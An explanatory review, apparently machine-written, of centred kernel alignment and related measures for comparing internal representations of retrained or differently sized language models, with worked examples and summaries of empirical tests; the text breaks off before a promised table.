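# Comparing the internal representations of retrained and differently sized language models with CKA

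## Residual streams, attention heads and the problem of comparing retrained models

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two neural networks represent the same inputs. Researchers use it to compare networks whose internal numbers have no common labelling, including language models trained more than once. Suppose two teams train the same architecture on the same data and change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and any other random choices in the run. Are the resulting models the same inside? In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask nearly this question about one kind of component, the attention head. They call each retrained model a refit.

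Models with similar outputs can work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two tiny networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay after the input, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from a single interior unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The comparison therefore has to be made inside the models, which requires knowing what their parts are.

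### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's width, which runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most language models since, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, write one layer as two additions:

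x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields the prediction of the next token. (Real models also normalise the vector before a sublayer uses it, a step the equations leave out.)

Each sublayer adds its output to x rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector at a token position is the original token vector plus every sublayer update so far. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. In the paper's terms, a sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Many neurons also have to share the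 stream's dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons up to that point outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

An attention sublayer consists of several attention heads working in parallel; GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each token i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every token j up to and including i, and these weights sum to one. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then mixes information from those tokens in the given proportions and writes the result into the stream at position i:

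h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here W_V and W_O are matrices that the head learned in training. The sublayer's update is the sum of h(x) over all its heads. Elhage and colleagues stress that A determines which tokens the head takes information from, and W_O W_V separately determines what information it carries over. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore write quite different vectors, so matching patterns are only partial evidence that two heads do the same thing.

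### Reordering and rotation

Two models can compute exactly the same function and still have residual streams that differ coordinate by coordinate. This is because a network's weights have symmetries, meaning changes that relabel its internals without changing its outputs. We therefore can't compare two retrained models by feeding both the same sentences and checking whether each coordinate of the first model's stream behaves like the same coordinate of the second's.

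Permutation is the simpler symmetry. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron, or hidden unit), and multiplies by a second matrix. Swapping two hidden units, along with the matching rows of the first matrix and columns of the second, leaves the output unchanged. The attention heads in a layer can also be reordered without changing the output, because the sublayer adds up their outputs. Twelve heads can be ordered in 12! (about 479 million) ways. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that someone who finds an interesting head at position 1 of layer 3 therefore has no reason to expect its counterpart in a retrained model to be at the same position rather than elsewhere in that layer.

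The residual stream permits more than reordering. Let R be a rotation of the space in which the stream's vectors live. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, so that everything arrives there rotated, and replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by W Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Then

(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x

and every head and neuron receives the same numbers as before. The predictions do not change, although every coordinate of the stream does. If there were no normalisation, any invertible linear map would do in place of R. Normalisation narrows the choice. RMSNorm, a common variety, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation or reflection preserves that quantity, and a map that stretches some directions more than others does not. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation, states the exact result: a coupled rotation of all the matrices that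 touch the stream leaves the transformer's function as it was.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a trained model with a suitable form of RMSNorm. They rotated its matrices at random, and the loss rose from about 3.02 nats by much less than the ordinary variation between seeds. They tested floating-point rounding in the same experiment.

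A stream with only two coordinates shows how rotation affects a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison. Suppose a model represents two uncorrelated features of equal variance, a and b, as (a, b). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes this to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The first coordinates of the two versions now have a correlation of 0.71, and reordering the coordinates cannot restore it to 1. With 1,280 coordinates and a random rotation, the typical correlation would fall to about 0.03 in size. A researcher who compared individual coordinates would wrongly conclude that these two versions of the same model were unrelated.

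Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if one model gives two sentences nearby vectors, a rotated copy gives them equally close ones. CKA uses this by comparing tables of similarities between inputs instead of vector coordinates. Attention patterns avoid the rotation problem because their rows and columns are token positions, which are the same for every retrained model that processes the same text. A researcher can therefore compare two patterns directly after deciding which heads to pair.

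### Axes that training favours

This symmetry holds for the function that a finished network computes, but training does not quite respect it in practice. If it did, the axes of the residual stream would be arbitrary and large features would be spread over many coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah counted 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer.

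LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, was an obvious possible cause of the outliers. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. But when they replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that works identically in every rotated basis, the outliers were as extreme as before. Rounding error did not explain them either. By elimination, they provisionally concluded that the cause was Adam, the standard optimiser, which scales the update of each weight by a running record of that weight's own gradients. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, supports this conclusion with a 12-million-parameter model that showed no favoured axes when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

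*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration on a small matrix-fitting task. Rotating the starting point changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size, while reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs changed nothing beyond rounding error. Neither the rotation nor the reordering and sign flips affected the result of ordinary gradient descent.

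Adam distinguishes the axes from other directions, but neither Adam nor random initialization distinguishes one axis from another. Every retrained model may well have outlier coordinates, but nothing makes them the same coordinates in each model, so Adam's effect on the axes doesn't make it any safer to match coordinates by index.

### Circuits and the universality hypothesis

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, usually by studying circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, often one that responds to a recognisable property of the input, and a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In transformers, a circuit is often a short list of attention heads. The best-known example is the induction circuit, in which one head records,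 at each position, which token came just before. A later head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after that occurrence will come next.

Olah and colleagues also proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, included curve detectors found in several image-recognition networks of different design. They did not think the circuits programme would collapse if the hypothesis were false, but they thought it would change which research was worth doing. Researchers could hope for something like a periodic table of features if the hypothesis held, and would otherwise have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

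Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that the models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They tested both forms on networks small enough to understand almost completely, trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock or performing one shuffle after another. The networks all used the same algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads off the answer. But several families of matrices usually work for a given group, and the families a network used varied with the random seed. Across 50 runs on the group of 120 ways to shuffle five objects, the networks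 most often used two families, sometimes more, and not always the same ones. They took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

How much it counts against the strong form depends on the level at which one describes a circuit. In 2023, for example, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks trained on identical data had learned wholly different circuits for clock arithmetic. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) replies that these circuits have equivalent geometry, so universality remains possible. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) defines two seeds as having learned the same features if some rotation makes their feature directions match. Trott lists five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight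 space they occupy. Circuits can correspond more closely in some of these respects than in others. Across nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models (a family of open models released for research), heads that attend to the previous token emerged at very similar points in training, but their positions varied more.

Larger language models do show differences between seeds that a rotation would not remove. He et al. took five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their seed, and gave them sentences in which the correct next word is one of two names mentioned earlier. They transplanted the activations of chosen heads from one prompt's run into another's, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the answer change to match the transplant. All the models were at least 98.9% accurate. With a required success rate of 95%, some seeds needed two heads and others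 three. This difference is small, and at a looser threshold all five models needed two. The team's 30 recurrent networks, all perfect at their task, varied more widely. Ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

### What depends on the answer

Developers retrain models regularly, and many interpretability tools and findings are specific to one set of weights. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property, such as whether a statement is false, from a model's activations; a monitor applies a probe or a similar tool while the model is in use. Even in the best case, where the retrained model is a rotated copy of the original, the old probe will use the wrong direction. Developers can fix this easily by estimating the rotation or fitting the probe again. If the retrained model does the task through different heads, rotation doesn't help, and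 researchers have to establish again any claim that a particular head performs a particular function. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* therefore predicts that tools defined on activations will carry over between seeds better than tools defined on weights. The evidence for this so far comes from a two-layer toy model and a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it would also appear in a model trained with a different random seed. Bali and colleagues see this as a danger for safety-critical uses and for science. A circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease may seem to explain the disease, but until researchers find it across seeds, it may be an accident of one training run.

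*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the two hypotheses slightly differently. Under weak universality, algorithms and computational patterns recur even where models encode them in different internal representations, and recurring attention patterns are cited as evidence. Under strong universality, the representations themselves converge. These definitions would suggest that attention patterns recur more readily than representations. Yet Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream looks similar across retrained GPT-style models, while the attention heads that write into it match less well. It is unclear how the residual stream can be similar when the head outputs added into it are less so, and whether the similarity scores are good enough to show that it is.

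## How CKA and related measures are computed

CKA takes each model's table of similarities between inputs and measures how closely the two tables agree. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), but the statistic is older. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts that Cristianini and colleagues defined the alignment of two kernels (tables of similarities), and that Cortes and colleagues added the centring step in 2012. The simplest form of CKA equals the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976.

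### From activations to a score

The calculation starts with n inputs, which may be tokens, sentences or images. The researcher runs both models on all of them, takes the vector each model produces at a chosen point in the network, and stacks each model's vectors as the rows of a matrix. The first model gives a matrix X with n rows and p₁ columns, and the second gives Y with n rows and p₂ columns. Row i must correspond to the same input in both matrices.

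Each matrix then yields a Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ for the first model and L = YYᵀ for the second. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the first model's vectors for inputs i and j. It is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions.

The next step is to centre K. Let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adds back the overall mean. Shifting each column of X to have mean zero over the inputs has the same effect. Without centring, any two models that each add a large constant vector to every input's representation would appear similar, because every entry of K would be large and positive for both.

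CKA is the normalised inner product of the two centred matrices:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, and ‖A‖ = √⟨A, A⟩ is the Frobenius norm. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. With dot products as the similarities, the cosine is 1 when one centred table is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when no coordinate of one model correlates with any coordinate of the other.

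K and L are both n by n whatever the widths p₁ and p₂, so CKA can compare a stream of width 768 with one of width 1,280 without any mapping between them.

Kornblith and colleagues write the same quantity through the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

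CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L))

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying all of a model's activations by a constant changes HSIC, and the division in CKA removes that effect.

For dot products there is a shorter formula. If the columns of X and Y already have mean zero, then ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖YᵀX‖², and

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This is linear CKA. The entries of YᵀX are, up to a constant, the covariances between each coordinate of one model and each coordinate of the other, so the agreement between two tables of input similarities equals a sum of squared covariances between coordinates. The formula also saves memory. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 tokens, for which a Gram matrix has 5.7 billion entries. For two models of width 1,280, YᵀX has 1.6 million entries.

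Other kernels replace the dot product with another measure of similarity. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel uses

K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With a small σ only very close inputs count as similar, and with a very large one the score approaches linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs (0.2, 0.4 or 0.8), which keeps the score unchanged if all activations double. They found that the RBF and linear versions usually gave similar results and used the linear one by default. It has become nearly universal, according to Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

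### The weight of large directions

A third way of writing linear CKA shows which parts of a representation the score depends on. Any centred X has a singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal. Multiplying out,

XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ = Σ_i λ_i u_i u_iᵀ

V, which holds the model's own coordinate axes, has cancelled. Each u_i is a list of n numbers, one per input, that gives the inputs' positions along the model's ith principal direction, scaled to length 1. λ_i is the variance along that direction, up to the constant n − 1. Write the second model's directions and variances as v_j and μ_j. Since ⟨uuᵀ, vvᵀ⟩ = (u·v)², substituting both sums into the definition gives

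CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)² / (√Σ_i λ_i² √Σ_j μ_j²)

CKA takes every pair of principal directions, one from each model, squares their overlap, and weights it by the product of their variances. This weighting heavily favours directions with large variance. Suppose each model has one direction with variance 100 and a hundred others with variance 1, so that the large direction holds half of the total variance. If the two models share that direction and nothing else, CKA is 100² / (100² + 100) = 0.99.

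Kornblith and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers they trained from different starting weights. Two networks shared mainly their highest-variance directions, and the number of shared directions was far smaller than the number of dimensions in the layer. The last layer before the output had about 10 shared directions, matching the number of image classes. This weighting may affect language models more, because Dettmers and others found outlier coordinates in their residual streams. Centring removes an outlier that has the same value for every input, but one that varies between inputs can account for much of the score.

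### Four inputs, three answers

A pair of very small models is enough to make common similarity measures disagree. Take four inputs and three patterns over them, with one number per input:

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ each have length 1, sum to zero (so they need no centring) and have a dot product of zero with the other two. Model A has two coordinates, whose values over the inputs are 3u₁ and u₂. Model B also has two, with values 3u₁ and u₃.

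| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) |
| 4 | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) |

Both models separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 in the same way. Their second coordinates have a ninth as much variance as their first and are uncorrelated with each other.

In both Gram matrices, the diagonal entries are 2.5 and the entries for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 are 2. For model A, the entries for the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 are −2, and those for 1–4 and 2–3 are −2.5. For model B, these two values are swapped. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives 4 × 6.25 + 4 × 4 + 8 × 5 = 81. The same calculation for either matrix with itself gives 82, so linear CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.

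This number is quicker to compute with the spectral form. The variances are 9 and 1 in each model, and only u₁ overlaps with any direction in the other model, so the numerator is 9 × 9 = 81. Each square root in the denominator is √(9² + 1²) = √82, so CKA is 81/82.

Procrustes alignment instead looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one model's points as close as possible to the other's. The normalised Procrustes similarity is the cosine of the angle that remains between the two matrices after this alignment. Harvey and colleagues give it as

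‖YᵀX‖_* / √(tr XᵀX · tr YᵀY)

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here YᵀX has a single nonzero entry, 9, and both traces are 9 + 1 = 10, so the similarity is 9/10.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's coordinates and a weighted sum of B's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until there is one for each dimension of the narrower model. In this example, both models contain u₁, so the first pair has a correlation of 1. The second pair is u₂ from one model and u₃ from the other, which have a correlation of 0, so the mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

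The three measures differ here only in how much weight they give the shared direction relative to the unshared one. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the shared direction counts 81 times as much as the other. Procrustes similarity weights each direction by its variance, a ratio of 9 to 1, and CCA weights both equally. Replacing the factor 3 with s in both models gives a CKA of s⁴/(s⁴ + 1), a Procrustes similarity of s²/(s² + 1) and a mean canonical correlation of 1/2. All three are equal when s is 1. When s is 10, CKA is 0.9999 and Procrustes similarity is 0.99, while the mean canonical correlation is still 0.5.

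None of the weightings measures how much the rest of the network depends on a direction. A later layer could apply large weights to the small second coordinate, so that its output depends on that coordinate. Models A and B would then behave differently on inputs 3 and 4 despite a CKA of 0.99.

### What CKA ignores, and the argument for it

Rotating or reflecting the vectors of either model leaves CKA unchanged, because a rotation or reflection matrix Q has QQᵀ = I, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering coordinates is a special case. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number, or adding the same vector to every input's representation, also leaves CKA unchanged. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lists the same invariances for the scale-free Procrustes distance.

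CKA can change under a general invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions more than others. If the second coordinate of model A is stretched by a factor of nine, CKA between the original and stretched versions is only 0.22, even though the next layer could undo the stretch exactly by dividing the matching weights by nine. CCA gives the same pair a perfect score.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) preferred measures that ignore all such maps, because these can compare layers and architectures that have no natural alignment. Kornblith and colleagues granted that an invertible map need not change how a network operates if the next layer compensates, but gave several reasons against ignoring it.

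One reason is that an invertible linear map can turn any representation with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs into any other such representation. A measure that these maps don't change must give all of them the same score. The four-input example is close to this limit, since centred patterns over four inputs have only three dimensions. If model A gains a third coordinate equal to 0.001u₃ and model B gains one equal to 0.001u₂, each model spans all three dimensions. The mean canonical correlation then rises from 0.5 to 1, while CKA stays at 0.99.

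Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the relative scale of a representation's directions carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, so stretching a representation changes what a network goes on to learn from it. Networks they trained from different starting weights had similar large principal directions, and therefore similar distances between inputs. A measure that ignores relative scale cannot distinguish a pair of networks that match only in their large directions from a pair that match only in their small ones. A measure that ignores both rotations and separate rescalings of each coordinate has the same problem, because these together produce every invertible linear map.

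Rotations, in contrast, leave the course of plain gradient descent statistically unchanged if the starting weights favour no direction. This part of the argument is weaker for language models, because Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, but the normalisation step provides another reason. With RMSNorm, the rest of the model can compensate for a rotation, reflection or uniform scaling of the stream (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero), but generally not for an uneven stretch. CKA is also unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but changes under an uneven stretch.

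The empirical case for CKA rested on a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had identical architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the researchers used a similarity measure to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same position if the measure is good. Linear CKA gave the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. The variants of CCA scored between 1.4% and 15.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Unnormalised HSIC reached only 22.2%, so the division in the CKA formula matters a good deal. Bandwidth also matters, since the accuracy of the RBF version fell from 99.1% to 80.6% when σ was reduced from 0.4 to 0.2 of the median distance.

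The test assumes that layers at the same position represent inputs most similarly, which is plausible for identical architectures. It also checks only whether the right layer ranks highest. A measure could pass while scoring every pair of layers above 0.9, so passing does not show how to interpret a particular score.

### Measures that ignore more, or less

Harvey and colleagues count more than 30 similarity measures in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Most of the measures used on language models are related to CCA, Procrustes alignment or CKA, or compare distances and neighbours directly.

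CCA counts all directions equally, however little variance they have. Whitening both representations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance, makes linear CKA equal to the mean squared canonical correlation (up to a factor when the widths differ). Raghu and colleagues regarded low-variance directions as mostly noise, so their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first discards the smallest principal directions, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations of the rest. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, 25 directions were enough to keep nearly the full accuracy of a layer with 512 neurons. But the SVCCA score depends on the variance threshold. In the four-input example, the shared direction holds 90% of the variance, so a threshold of 99% keeps both directions and gives 0.5, while a threshold of 90% keeps only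 the shared one and gives 1.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which needs no cutoff. It weights each canonical correlation by how much that canonical direction overlaps with one model's original coordinates, measured as the sum of the absolute dot products. For models A and B, the weights are 3 and 1, and the score is 0.75. The sum depends on the choice of axes, so PWCCA is not exactly invariant even to rotation. The score can also change when the two models swap roles. The same is true of linear regression, which measures how much of one model's variance a linear function of the other can predict (90% in the example).

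Procrustes distance is the total Euclidean distance that remains between two sets of points after the best rotation or reflection. Its square is tr XᵀX + tr YᵀY − 2‖YᵀX‖_*, which for models A and B is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the best rotation without an iterative search. The same formula works for models of different widths, and is then equivalent to padding the narrower model's activations with zeros. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out that the plain distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, but the angular form, whose cosine is the normalised similarity above, does not.

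Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from one model to another is never more than the total distance by way of a third. That makes it suitable for clustering many models. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) extends it to a family of distances, each found by minimising over the transformations a researcher chooses to ignore. Ignoring rotations gives the Procrustes distance, and whitening the data beforehand gives distances close to CCA, as *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) explains. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations limits the average difference in what a classifier could decode from them.

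Harvey and colleagues showed that Procrustes distance can be computed from the two Gram matrices alone, without fitting a rotation, so it uses the same information as linear CKA. Representations that match perfectly on one measure also match perfectly on the other, but they found that the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three on random matrices. They also derived bounds on how far the scores can diverge, which loosen as the representations gain dimensions. A CKA of 0.9 in one study is therefore not comparable to a Procrustes similarity of 0.9 in another.

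Representational similarity analysis (RSA), from neuroscience, builds a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two tables. The squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, so it can be computed from the Gram matrix K. RSA is more a family of methods than a single measure, and the choice of method affects the result. For models A and B, the ordinary correlation between squared distances is 0.98, but the rank correlation is 0.5. Some versions replace Euclidean distance with the correlation between two activation vectors across their coordinates. Murphy and colleagues note that these versions are sensitive to rotation.

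Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap discards most of the distances. For each input, it lists the k closest other inputs in each model, and the score is the average fraction of inputs the two lists share. In the example, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. The second-nearest neighbours all differ, so the overlap falls to 0.5 for k = 2. The number of inputs matters as much as k, because the ten nearest neighbours among 100,000 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,000. A hybrid, CKNNA, computes CKA using only the pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula, which reduces to ordinary CKA when the neighbourhood includes every pair.

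Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange several of these measures by how much information each uses. The distances between inputs in a model's representation determine the order of those distances from smallest to largest. That order determines how the other inputs rank by distance from any given input, and this ranking determines the input's nearest neighbours. None of these steps can be reversed, so two models can have the same neighbours for every input but quite different distances. For example, a nonlinear change that preserves the order of all distances keeps every input's neighbours the same but can still lower CKA.

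| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score for models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 0.99 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 of median distance) | As for linear CKA | Above 0.999 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | As for linear CKA | 0.90 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Shifts and any invertible linear map | 0.50 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | Shifts and invertible linear maps that do not alter which directions are kept | 0.50 |
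| PWCCA | Shifts and uniform scaling | 0.75 |
| RSA, correlation of squared distances | As for linear CKA, and adding a constant to all squared distances | 0.98 |
| RSA, rank correlation | Any change that keeps all distances in order | 0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2 | Any change that keeps each input's two nearest neighbours | 0.50 |

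### Choices for a residual stream

A researcher applying linear CKA to a transformer also has to decide whether each input is a token or a whole prompt. If the inputs are tokens, every position in every text gives one row of X, so a few thousand sentences give tens of thousands of rows. Many of the similarities may then reflect little more than the words themselves. Two occurrences of "the", for example, may lie close together in both models simply because they are the same word. If the inputs are prompts, each text gives one row, usually the vector at its last token or an average over its tokens. This puts more weight on information from the text as a whole but gives far fewer rows. Tokens line up between retrained versions of a model because they share a tokenizer, but models from different developers often split text differently, which makes whole prompts easier to match.

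The site within the layer also matters. "The representation at layer 6" could mean the residual stream after that layer, the normalised vector that a sublayer takes as input, or the update that a sublayer adds to the stream. Diehl Martinez and colleagues computed CKA on the attention and MLP updates, not on the stream. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier measured how much the choice of site can affect results. They repeated their layer-matching test on ten transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German, and took activations at four points in each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of sublayers matched correctly; guessing would give about 8%.

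| Measure | After normalisation | After learned scaling | Sublayer update | Residual stream after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 of median distance) | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

All the measures did far better than chance, but CKA no longer had the large lead it had on convolutional networks. On the residual stream, linear CKA did markedly worse than CCA, which it had beaten by more than 80 percentage points on images. One likely reason is that consecutive states of the stream differ by a single update. If a few high-variance directions persist from one sublayer to the next, they dominate linear CKA and make the sublayers hard to distinguish, whereas CCA weights all directions equally. Kornblith and colleagues observed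 something similar in ResNets, image networks that also add each block's output to a running sum. Activations taken after an addition resembled one another across the network, unlike those taken inside the blocks.

The first two columns differ because of normalisation. Between those two sites, the model only multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. This scaling does not affect CCA, whose score stays at 87.8%, but linear CKA rises from 78.6% to 95.6%, so the learned scales evidently carry information that is consistent between retrained models. Two studies could therefore report different CKA scores for "the input to the attention sublayer" merely because one measured it before the scaling and the other after.

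Researchers can also scale each vector to unit length before comparing models, as Shi and colleagues do. CKA ignores the overall scale of the matrix but is sensitive to differences in vector length between inputs. If one token out of a thousand has a vector so long that it accounts for nearly all the variance in both models, the leading principal direction mainly separates that token from the rest, and CKA is close to 1 however the models represent the other 999. Scaling the vectors prevents this but discards any information in their lengths.

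For retrained models, the natural comparison is between layers with the same index. Models of different depths have no such pairing, so researchers either match layers by relative depth or compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Several of the studies that Shi and colleagues examine report the highest score among all the pairs. Taking the highest score also raises the score that unrelated models would reach by chance. Ordinary CKA is also high for unrelated random matrices when the number of inputs is small relative to the layer width, so Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version whose values range from −1 to 1.

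## Tests of whether CKA can be trusted

The best way to judge a similarity measure is to apply it to representations whose relationship researchers already know. Kornblith and colleagues did this by checking that CKA matches the corresponding layers of retrained networks. Later studies used harder cases, including layers with most of their content deleted and matrices of pure noise. Much of this work dates from before 2025 and used image networks or older language models, but the weaknesses it found come from the CKA formula itself, so they apply to newer models too.

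### BERT models that differ only in their seed

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran an early test on retrained copies of BERT, a transformer language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. They took five pairs of BERT base models (12 layers, width 768) with different pretraining seeds and measured the distance from every layer of the first model in each pair to every layer of both models. For CKA and PWCCA, the distance is one minus the similarity.

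One test of a similarity measure is whether it puts layer 7 of a model closer to layer 7 of a copy retrained from a new seed than to distant layers of the first model. PWCCA failed this test because it put the two layer 7s further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the first model, so a new seed appeared to matter more than a large change of depth. CKA did better, and put layer 7 of the first model closer to layer 7 of the retrained copy than to its own layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance fell between the two, since layers of the first model had to be four or five away from layer 7 before it rated them as more distant than the retrained layer 7.

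CKA did much worse in their second test. They took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, where guessing would give 50%. For each measure, they recorded how much they had to delete before the distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the typical distance between models trained from different seeds.

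| Measure | Directions deleted before the distance exceeds that between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Removing all but about 23 of a layer's 768 directions moves it no further from the original, as measured by CKA, than retraining the model does. Ding and colleagues attribute this to CKA's weighting of directions by squared variance. A high CKA between two retrained models may therefore reflect agreement on about two dozen directions, while the probe evidently used many more.

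Both tests rely on intuitions about which differences should matter, so Ding and colleagues also compared the measures with differences in performance. In each benchmark, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and checked whether representations further from it, according to each measure, also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely.

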